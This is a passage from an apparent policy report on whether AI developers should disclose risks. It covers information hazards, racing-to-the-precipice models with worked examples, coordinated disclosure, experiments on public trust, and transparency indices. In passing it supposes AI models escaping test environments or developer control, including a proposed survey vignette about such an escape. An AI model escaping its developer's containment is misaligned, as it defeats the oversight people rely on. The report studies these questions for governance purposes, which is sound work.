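Anthropic said it withheld that evidence partly to avoid helping its competitors. Defenders of secrecy can accept such a reason without believing that developers are especially honest. They argue that some accurate and important findings about AI do more harm once public, because they help attackers, reveal valuable methods or make rivals hurry.

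### Details that help attackers and imitators

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the harm that spreading true information can do. A company that tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon ends up with a record of the model's most helpful answers. That record would be strong evidence for an outside expert, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist. If the company published it, one malicious reader could do more harm than thousands of honest readers could prevent. The company also couldn't take the information back, whereas if it waited, it could still publish later.

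Less dangerous details can still be valuable to competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that explains how its internal models relate to its public ones may reveal a new training run long before release. Describing how it uses its models internally could also give rivals ideas for uses they hadn't thought of. Foreign governments would also read what companies disclose. A reader who commented on Transformer's call for openness worried about leaks to hostile states, and asked whether governments could require disclosure without leading developers to hide their models.

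Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the spread of methods could affect safety as well as profits. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose an advanced system needs another six months of work to make it controllable after everything else is finished. A company with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would probably be overtaken by a competitor that skipped it. A narrow lead also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

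This is an argument for keeping some things secret, and Bostrom did not extend it to everything. The paper reaches a different verdict on each kind of openness:

- Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided that not too much else leaks out with them.
- Openness about a project's goals and governance is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to cut corners.
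- Openness about capabilities and forecasts has mixed effects. It helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race.
- Openness about scientific methods and code is risky when advanced AI is near, but much less so when it is far off.

The last of these verdicts suggests that a company could start open and become secretive later. The drawback, according to Bostrom, is that if a company can change its mind, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

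### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Bostrom's worry about races draws on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

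A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The paper calculates the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. With n teams, the result depends on what they know:

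- **No team knows any capability, even its own.** Each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The strongest team chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

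The simplest formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss when a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

When two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2 and know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/2. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

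If both teams can see everything and their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1, the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.1. If it were any more careful, the weaker team could overtake it by taking a bigger risk. At 0.4, the weaker team could match that score only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain if it won. The stronger team therefore wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, with a 25% chance of disaster. When both teams see everything, the chance of disaster averages 5/12, or about 42%, over all possible pairs of capabilities.

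In this example the risk rises from zero to 33% to 42% as the teams learn more. A strong team that can't see its rivals assumes it is probably well ahead, but one that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

In September 2026, a rumour prompted OpenAI to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, which belong to a set of famous questions in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company's researchers had heard that someone had solved two of the problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set its newest internal model to work the same day, September 1. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution to one of the problems, about the motion of fluids, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

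The case shows how quickly a developer can react to news of someone else's progress. It doesn't show that the developer will take more risks, since OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. The two mathematicians behind the rumour, one of whom works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem, not the one OpenAI thought they had. Because of secrecy, OpenAI was responding to an exaggerated account of their work.

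### Does the model apply to risk disclosures?

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but developers test their own AI systems, so it is no longer possible. They could still be kept from knowing about each other's systems, but in the model, sharing that knowledge can either increase or reduce safety.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster if e = 1, µ = 2 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
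|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, where the teams are less hostile and gain more by cutting corners, they are safer if they can see each other's capabilities. With two teams and e = 0.5, the formulas make openness safer whenever µ is below about 1.67. Nobody has measured e or µ for real developers, so the model can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic should keep their capabilities secret from each other.

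A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), models a race between countries to deploy a dangerous military technology and finds a similar ambiguity. Countries that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart in the race and compete less, or that they are close and take more risks.

A bigger difficulty is that the racing model concerns knowledge of capabilities, while most disclosure proposals concern risks and safeguards. A developer can say who may use an internal model, what it forbids the model to do and how staff report problems without revealing much about its lead. It can also publish most of its safety research. But the most serious findings are often about capabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned the public but also told competitors what it had built. A developer that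 reports that AI is greatly accelerating its research likewise informs both the public and its competitors.

A safety warning can reveal that a laboratory is ahead of its rivals, even if the warning has no technical content. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of danger and can either publish a warning or stay silent. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival learns that racing is riskier than it thought, but also that the laboratory is probably ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

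In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories lose the most when that happens, so only 18% of those with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. If a law forced all of them to publish, the rival would speed up every time, because a larger share of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories. Adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that prompt the rival to speed up to 8% and prevents more than six times as much accident risk.

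Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so they don't measure the size of the effect in real companies. OpenAI expanded its programme for cyber defenders a week after the announcement about Mythos Preview, but public records can't show whether the announcement changed its release schedule. One result of the model favours openness. If a laboratory's only reward for issuing warnings is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though they cause its rival to speed up, but other rewards, such as publicity, can undo this reduction.

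### When rivals can check each other and slow down

The teams in the racing model choose their safety once and can't make agreements. If e is 0.5 and the stronger team leads by 0.1, that team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If both teams promised complete safety and kept the promise, the stronger one would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.5. However, the weaker team could cheat and win by lowering its safety to just under 0.9, for an expected payoff of almost 0.9. The stronger team has little reason to rely on the promise unless it can detect cheating in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that such agreements require.

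*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that watch each other and can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the companies face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. They can race, or they can keep pace with safety research, each knowing that if it goes faster, the other will start racing too.

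Hidden internal models weaken that threat. If rivals see a company's progress only after a delay L, the company can race unnoticed during that time and gain a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, it gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before anyone responds. If the danger is small, the companies won't hold back, however short the delay. If the danger is large enough, they can limit themselves to the pace of safety research even when the delay is long. At intermediate levels of danger, they can do this only if the delay is short. An evaluator inside each company could shorten it.

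This is a strong reply to the racing model, because information that tempts a company to cut corners in a single contest can also help it cooperate in a long one. But more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, companies are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. Faster detection reduces what each company loses by waiting for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, more transparency can therefore make an early halt harder to achieve, until detection becomes fast enough to make it easier again.

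Rivals might also share some information in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, describes a pact in which the rival that is ahead shares some of its discoveries and the one behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

### Delayed publication

Computer security has a long-standing compromise for information that helps both attackers and defenders. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Suppose it reports a flaw on March 1. If the maker releases a repair on April 20, Project Zero waits until May 20 to publish, so that users have 30 days to install it. If there is no repair by May 30, it publishes anyway. In 2025 the team also began naming the affected product about a week after each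 report, without describing the flaw.

The delay protects users, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. It publicly described what the model could do but, as Ding notes, handled the details of unfixed flaws through coordinated disclosure.

Some information stays dangerous for longer than a few months. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from studies that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A short delay would not have removed the danger, because no fix was coming that would make the methods harmless. The board changed its advice after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both came out in 2012.

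News of a developer's lead becomes less sensitive over time, as competitors catch up. But delaying disclosure long enough to protect the lead would be hard to justify, because the public might want to object during those months.

AI also lacks an outsider who sets a deadline for disclosure. Project Zero can publish a flaw if the software company does nothing, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can keep quiet indefinitely unless an employee speaks out or a law requires a report. Legislators could set a deadline by requiring the developer to tell a regulator immediately and publish a summary by a fixed date, which only the regulator could extend.

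### Secrecy as a cover for negligence

A company with poor safeguards has at least as much reason to hide them as a company with good ones, and both can justify the secrecy in the same way. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be reluctant to share test results that expose weak safety practices. Before California had a disclosure law, Transformer argued that transparency was the only workable check on companies that faced no binding rules.

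Another reason to allow outside scrutiny, according to Bostrom, is that it may improve safety more than it speeds up the AI race. Developers can probably fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do.

Confidential review can provide much of that scrutiny without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards, which didn't require telling the public the details. AI developers could copy the secure methods that auditors in other industries already use to handle confidential documents.

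Confidential review still carries a risk of spying. Every reviewer is another person a foreign intelligence service can target, and a regulator that stores every developer's secrets is a more attractive target than any one developer. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and taking no copies.

Confidential review also can't keep a company's lead secret if the reviewers publish their conclusions. Competitors learned something important from METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, even without the redacted evidence. Withholding such a conclusion would keep it from voters as well as rivals. Confidential warnings may also reach too few of the people who could act on them. In Ding's model, a public warning can be safer when a confidential one would reach far fewer defenders.

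A company may want to hide its progress even from a regulator that keeps secrets well, because it fears that the government could take over its project. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a state to see when to take over a leading AI project.

Foreign governments would have little reason to rely on a private review by American officials. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want evidence it could check for itself, and some of that evidence would concern the capabilities both countries most want to hide.

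## Does disclosure make people trust a developer more?

Developers tend to assume that secrecy may also reduce the public's trust in a company. In *Clio* (2024), a paper about a tool for studying how people use its AI, Anthropic worried that some users would find the tool invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. It planned to guard against this by being "radically transparent" about what the tool did. Advocates of candour often assume the same, but critics such as the investor Gavin Baker think candour about danger has turned the public against AI.

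Polls can't show whether disclosure increases trust, because people who follow a company's disclosures closely probably differ from other people in many ways. Experiments can measure the effect of the information itself, because researchers randomly decide who receives it. Several teams have run such experiments with disclosures related to AI, although none disclosed anything as alarming as a catastrophic risk.

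### What people in Singapore valued in an AI company

Earlier research, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), linked transparency with trust in AI systems. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied trust in the companies that make those systems. In February 2024, they asked 600 people in Singapore to rate short descriptions of imaginary AI companies.

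Each description covered five subjects: how far the company explained its technology, its attitude to society and customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how wide a range of conditions its technology could handle. Each subject had three possible statements, which made 3⁵ = 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, which left 27 grades per person and 16,200 in all. They used these grades to estimate how many points each statement added to a company's grade.

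| What participants read about the company | Compared with | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| It fully explains how its technology works | No explanations | 1.82 |
| It explains selectively | No explanations | 0.87 |
| It foresees benefits for society and uses customer feedback | Neither | 1.52 |
| It follows international industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.62 |
| It follows national industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.47 |
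| Its technology copes with many complex environments | Only standard environments | 0.14 |

The article doesn't state the range of its grading scale, but it estimates that a company with the least-liked statement on every subject would get about 2.9, and one with the best-liked statements about 7.4. The lower-graded company could raise its grade to 4.7 by explaining its technology fully and changing nothing else. That gain of 1.8 points is 40% of the difference between the two companies.

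Participants also chose between pairs of companies that were identical except that each had a different strength. The company that gave full explanations won 72% of its pairings, and 63% of those against a company that followed international standards.

This is encouraging for advocates of openness, but participants read only one sentence saying that the company provided explanations, not the explanations themselves. *AI You Can Trust* (2025), a summary from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where two of the researchers work, concludes that the act of explaining matters, not whether people understand the explanation. The experiment can't show this, because participants were given no explanation to understand. Some may have imagined one they could follow. Others may have assumed that experts would read it and warn everyone if they found a problem, which is close to what Prissé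 and colleagues suggest. If so, a company could gain trust by publishing a long document that nobody checks.

The descriptions also contained no bad news. Explaining how a model works is different from admitting that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Such an admission would show both that the company was open and that its product was dangerous, but the experiment measured only the effect of openness. The experiment also didn't measure how much people value outside audits, because participants read that a company followed certain standards but not that anyone had checked.

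Selective explanations earned about half as much trust as full openness. This result may be the most relevant to developers, who usually redact their reports. Selective explanations earned slightly less trust when combined with certain other statements, and Prissé and colleagues wonder whether participants suspected those companies of hiding something.

### Admitting something unflattering

People who admit to using AI in their work are trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found this effect among more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust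 still fell when the person added that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and it fell even among people who often used AI themselves. But it fell further when someone else revealed that the person had used AI.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that other researchers have found similar penalties in journalism but mixed results in advertising. The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone began with four articles with no notice about AI. On later articles, some participants saw a one-line notice, while others saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

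The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale from 3 to 15. The one-line notice didn't lower it, and neither notice changed trust in political articles. Participants said they would subscribe to the news outlet in 50% of cases without a notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the detailed one. Yet when shown both notices, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the detailed one. With so few people, mostly from around a research campus, these figures are rough, and the drop from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance.

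These experiments tested the disclosure of AI use, which differs from a developer's disclosure that its AI could be dangerous. A professor who lets AI grade essays seems to have skipped work that students expected a person to do. Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because the use of AI seems less legitimate, according to Lucau and colleagues, but people expect an AI company to use AI. The students also had no reason to suspect their professor, whereas most Americans already worry that AI could threaten human survival. An admission of danger might tell them little new. It might persuade some that the company was at least being honest, or it might equally confirm their fears.

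Schilke's broader explanation probably does apply to developers. He told Ober that the credit people get for being open can be smaller than the penalty for what they reveal. In Singapore the imaginary companies revealed nothing bad, so they received only the credit. A developer that disclosed a serious danger would receive both credit and a penalty, and nobody has measured which would be larger. Developers may also lose trust by being found out, because people then learn both the unflattering fact and that it was kept from them.

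### News that frightens people

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) seems from its title to address a broader version of this question. In March and April 2024, 1,491 American adults read short reports on linguistics, medicine and dating. About half read about AI, including an algorithm that detects cervical cancer. The rest read about other science in the same fields, including an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. In every field, people who read about an AI advance trusted it less than the others trusted the non-AI advance. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in linguistics and 1.22 in dating (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

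The experiment shows that people trust news of AI advances less than news of other advances. It doesn't show that learning about AI lowers trust, because the researchers didn't measure anyone's trust beforehand or include a group that read no report. The reports also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. For dating, the AI report was about romance with chatbots, while the other was about the brain chemistry of love. A reader could easily believe both reports but still not trust a chatbot as a partner.

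The results hint at how a frightening disclosure might affect trust. The linguistics report described two of OpenAI's language models, and readers' greater fear statistically accounted for 0.12 of the 0.75 gap in trust. This is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the researchers randomised what people read but not how afraid they felt. But a report that a model might escape its developer's control would presumably frighten people more than one about its skill at translation.

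### Lessons from nuclear power, vaccines and public services

Trust is easier to lose than to gain, as Slovic argued in his 1993 paper on risk and trust. He had students rate how much 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic thought this was partly because accidents and lies are specific events that people notice, whereas good management is mostly a lack of events. An AI developer has the same difficulty, because news outlets report a model's escape from a test but not a month without one.

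The only item that substantially raised the students' trust described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant. The study was small and relied on students' guesses about their own reactions, but it suggests that people may respond more to outside control than to anything a company publishes.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which trust depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry. Most Americans already distrust AI developers, so they may discount a reassuring report and treat an alarming one as confirmation of their distrust.

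Health authorities that warn people about a vaccine's side effects are more like a developer disclosing a danger, because they are revealing possible harm from something they want people to accept. *Vaccine Confidence and Vaccine Hesitancy in Several Countries in Southeastern Europe*, a review of research, describes an experiment published in 2021 which found that openness about the possible side effects of COVID-19 vaccines reduced distrust of health authorities. This is the best evidence here that an institution can gain trust by disclosing bad news. But someone could conclude that officials were honest and still decide against the vaccine.

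Withholding or muddling information can also reduce trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, 265 of whom said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91% of the 265 blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. These are people's own explanations, and the survey included only those who were already hesitant. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, based on interviews in Germany, concludes that people need openness to trust the process but are also sensitive to unsettling news about side effects.

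Health officials can often say how common a side effect is and compare it with the danger of the disease, but a developer can't give a measured rate for an AI takeover. Disclosing the risk of a takeover would therefore leave people with more uncertainty than disclosing a side effect, so it may earn less trust.

O'Neill doubted the value of openness long before these studies. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) noted that British institutions had published more and more about themselves while reports of public mistrust grew. O'Neill thought people should worry more about deception than secrecy. Patients trust doctors who keep confidences, and friends trust each other without knowing everything about each other's lives. Publishing more material does not stop anyone from lying, and readers who can't sort or check it may end up more confused.

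The historical evidence is weaker than the argument. Scandals could have caused both the mistrust and the demands for openness, and trust might have fallen further if the information had not been published. O'Neill also doubts that trust really fell, since people kept using hospitals and the police even though they told pollsters they did not trust them. If she is right, the apparent fall in trust can't show that transparency failed.

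### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how people's trust changes when an AI developer discloses a catastrophic risk. The nearest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), covers an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, gave counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

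The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Soares doesn't work for a developer, and the survey had no question about trust in developers. The survey shows that people can become more worried after hearing arguments about catastrophe, but not what they would think of a company that made those arguments about its own product.

A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could write a news report about an imaginary developer whose model had escaped from a test environment, and randomly give each participant one of four versions:

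- The report describes the company and its model but doesn't mention the escape.
- The company publishes an account of the escape and the changes it has made since.
- The company publishes the same account, and an independent auditor confirms it.
- A journalist reveals the escape after the company has kept quiet about it.

Comparing the company's own account with silence would show whether disclosure raises or lowers trust. The escape is the same in the company's account and the journalist's story, so if participants trusted the company more after its own account, they would be giving it credit for honesty. The version with the auditor would show how much checking adds to trust.

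The researchers would need to ask about different kinds of trust separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has suitable questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. That survey averaged the answers with responses to a general question about trust in AI companies, which could be misleading in this experiment. Someone who read a frank account of an escape might become more confident in the company's motives but less confident in its ability to control its AI. If the two changes were equally large, they would cancel out in the average.

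The researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,570 across all versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two at the usual significance level. That is only slightly more than Nikolova and Angrisani had. The experiment would still measure first reactions to an imaginary company. To learn about real companies, pollsters could ask about several named developers before and after one of them published a serious finding, and see whether trust in that developer changed differently from trust in the others.

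### Trust that depends on safety

Disclosure should aim to help people trust careful developers more than careless ones, which is the well-placed trust that O'Neill recommends. Higher trust overall is a worse aim, and even a clear rise would not show that disclosure had worked. Suppose people give a careful developer and a careless one the same trust rating, 4 out of 7. If both publish impressive documents and both ratings rise to 5, people trust the industry more but can't tell the companies apart any better. If instead the careful developer's rating rises to 5 and the careless one's falls to 3, people are much better informed, but a poll about "AI companies" would show no change because the average is still 4.

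The proposed experiment could test for this by having half the participants read about a developer with strong safeguards and half about one with weak safeguards. The researchers would check whether disclosure widened the gap in trust between the two developers. Keeping the same sensitivity would require a larger sample of about 6,300 people, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about AI risk had more participants than that.

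Much of people's trust seems to rest on things that reveal little about catastrophic risk. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries, in which trust was associated with good experiences of using AI and feeling connected to it. A chatbot can be pleasant to use even if its developer couldn't contain a more dangerous model. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which surveyed 960 Americans, found gaps in their knowledge suggesting that even competent users can be unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop AI.

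Some advice to companies would make the problem worse. SUTD recommends nine ways to raise trust. Two of them, designing AI to be sociable and letting users customise it, are as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one.

Most people will never be able to judge a developer's safeguards for themselves, so they have to rely on rules and experts. They already seem to do this to some extent. In an international study that Lucau and colleagues discuss, trust in AI had a much stronger statistical link with confidence in how companies and governments manage AI (a coefficient of 0.62) than with knowledge and training (0.11). But that confidence can be misplaced. Romanians rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 versus 3.7 out of 7), although the same European AI Act covers both countries.

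O'Neill wanted institutions to account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers, partly in response to public suspicion of "safety-washing", or making a company look safer than it is. People would still need a reason to trust the auditors, and O'Neill accepts that nobody has a complete answer to who guards the guardians. But it is easier to judge whether an auditor is independent and can see the necessary records than to judge a 186-page risk report.

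Disclosure can also prompt people to check for themselves. Prajod and colleagues let readers spend tokens they believed were limited to see an article's source. Readers checked the source for 37% of political articles without a notice about AI and 54% of those with a detailed one, while their trust in the articles hardly changed. Many said they checked out of curiosity about the topic. Still, more checking is a sensible response to learning that AI helped write the news, and readers of a heavily redacted risk report can't check what it leaves out.

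If a developer truthfully reports that its safeguards are weak, people should trust those safeguards less, and a fall in trust would mean that disclosure was working. But a company that publishes reports to gain trust has a reason to leave such findings out. O'Neill warned that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth".

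## Are developers' disclosures complete and accurate?

A developer's disclosures can mislead people even if nobody lies. The company may leave out something important, publish it too late to be useful, or be wrong about its own systems. Outsiders can find omissions by checking a report against a fixed list of questions, and can find delays by checking publication dates. Finding an error usually requires access to the evidence behind the report, which very few outsiders have had.

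### What companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023, scores AI companies out of 100 on whether they disclose specific facts about their main model. These facts cover what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing power, as well as its abilities, its risks and how people use it after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell back in the third.

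| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method, which required companies to fill in a report. Those companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 items on average. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the list, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The three averages are a poor guide to the trend because they cover different groups of companies and partly different questions.

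The newcomers account for only part of the decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Harder questions may explain some of these drops, but in a few cases a company stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computation and energy used for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle in 2025, far below IBM's 95 and well above the 14 that xAI and Midjourney received. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, for which the researchers had to find the information themselves.

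The index is a rough guide to openness about catastrophic risk. A company earns points for describing its data suppliers and energy use, which have no bearing on whether its model could escape control, so IBM's score doesn't necessarily mean it has told the public more about extreme dangers than Anthropic has. The findings on testing are more relevant. Companies often publish the results of their risk tests but too little about their methods for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so this omission could hide errors in the results.

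Safety frameworks also have gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices that others already use.

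One group of criteria describes a checkable promise. A company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, then choose a measurable warning sign and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reaches the warning sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, or the company must pause. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate".

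Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise like that. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies' own staff than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account. They also found commitments that companies had weakened without explanation.

The researchers scored written commitments, so a careful company whose document lacked detail would score badly, and a careless company with a well-drafted document might score well. It may also be unfair to expect a young industry to match aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, so it examines the frameworks in less detail.

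AI developers look much more forthcoming about AI risks than large companies in general. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Language models helped sort the documents and classify the passages, and people checked every classification. Any statement that recognised a risk counted, even if the company didn't say what it was doing about it. Even by that standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points.

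The companies that mentioned AI risks mostly cited familiar ones such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had judged these among the most severe. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither had publicly traded shares when the researchers drew it in December 2025.

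Saeri and colleagues want every company to report on a standard set of AI risks, with additions for its industry and its role in AI. Readers would then notice if a company skipped a risk on the list, but not if it left something out of its account of that risk. A company could write three pages on misalignment, omit its worst finding, and still cover every risk on the list.

### Late and missing reports

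The best-known delays and omissions are from the spring of 2025, when Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Google said the first release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company might reasonably publish less about a minor model or a trial version, but these companies decided for themselves which models qualified, and people outside Google were already using the experimental version of Gemini.

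In 2026 the leading developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, and California now requires a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model. Developers could still use OpenAI's excuse for capable models trained below the law's computing threshold, because the law doesn't cover them.

Longer delays in disclosure now occur before a model's release. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card on the day it announced the model, but its staff had been using the model for six weeks before the public learned what it could do. Periodic reporting can add months of delay. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered February to July, so an event in early February could have been reported there half a year after it happened.

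Outsiders can detect these delays only if they know when they began. Anthropic told METR when each model, including those it never released, had become available to most of its employees. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Companies could publish such dates without describing how they built the models, though competitors would learn something about their pace of development.

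### What METR's reviewers could and couldn't check

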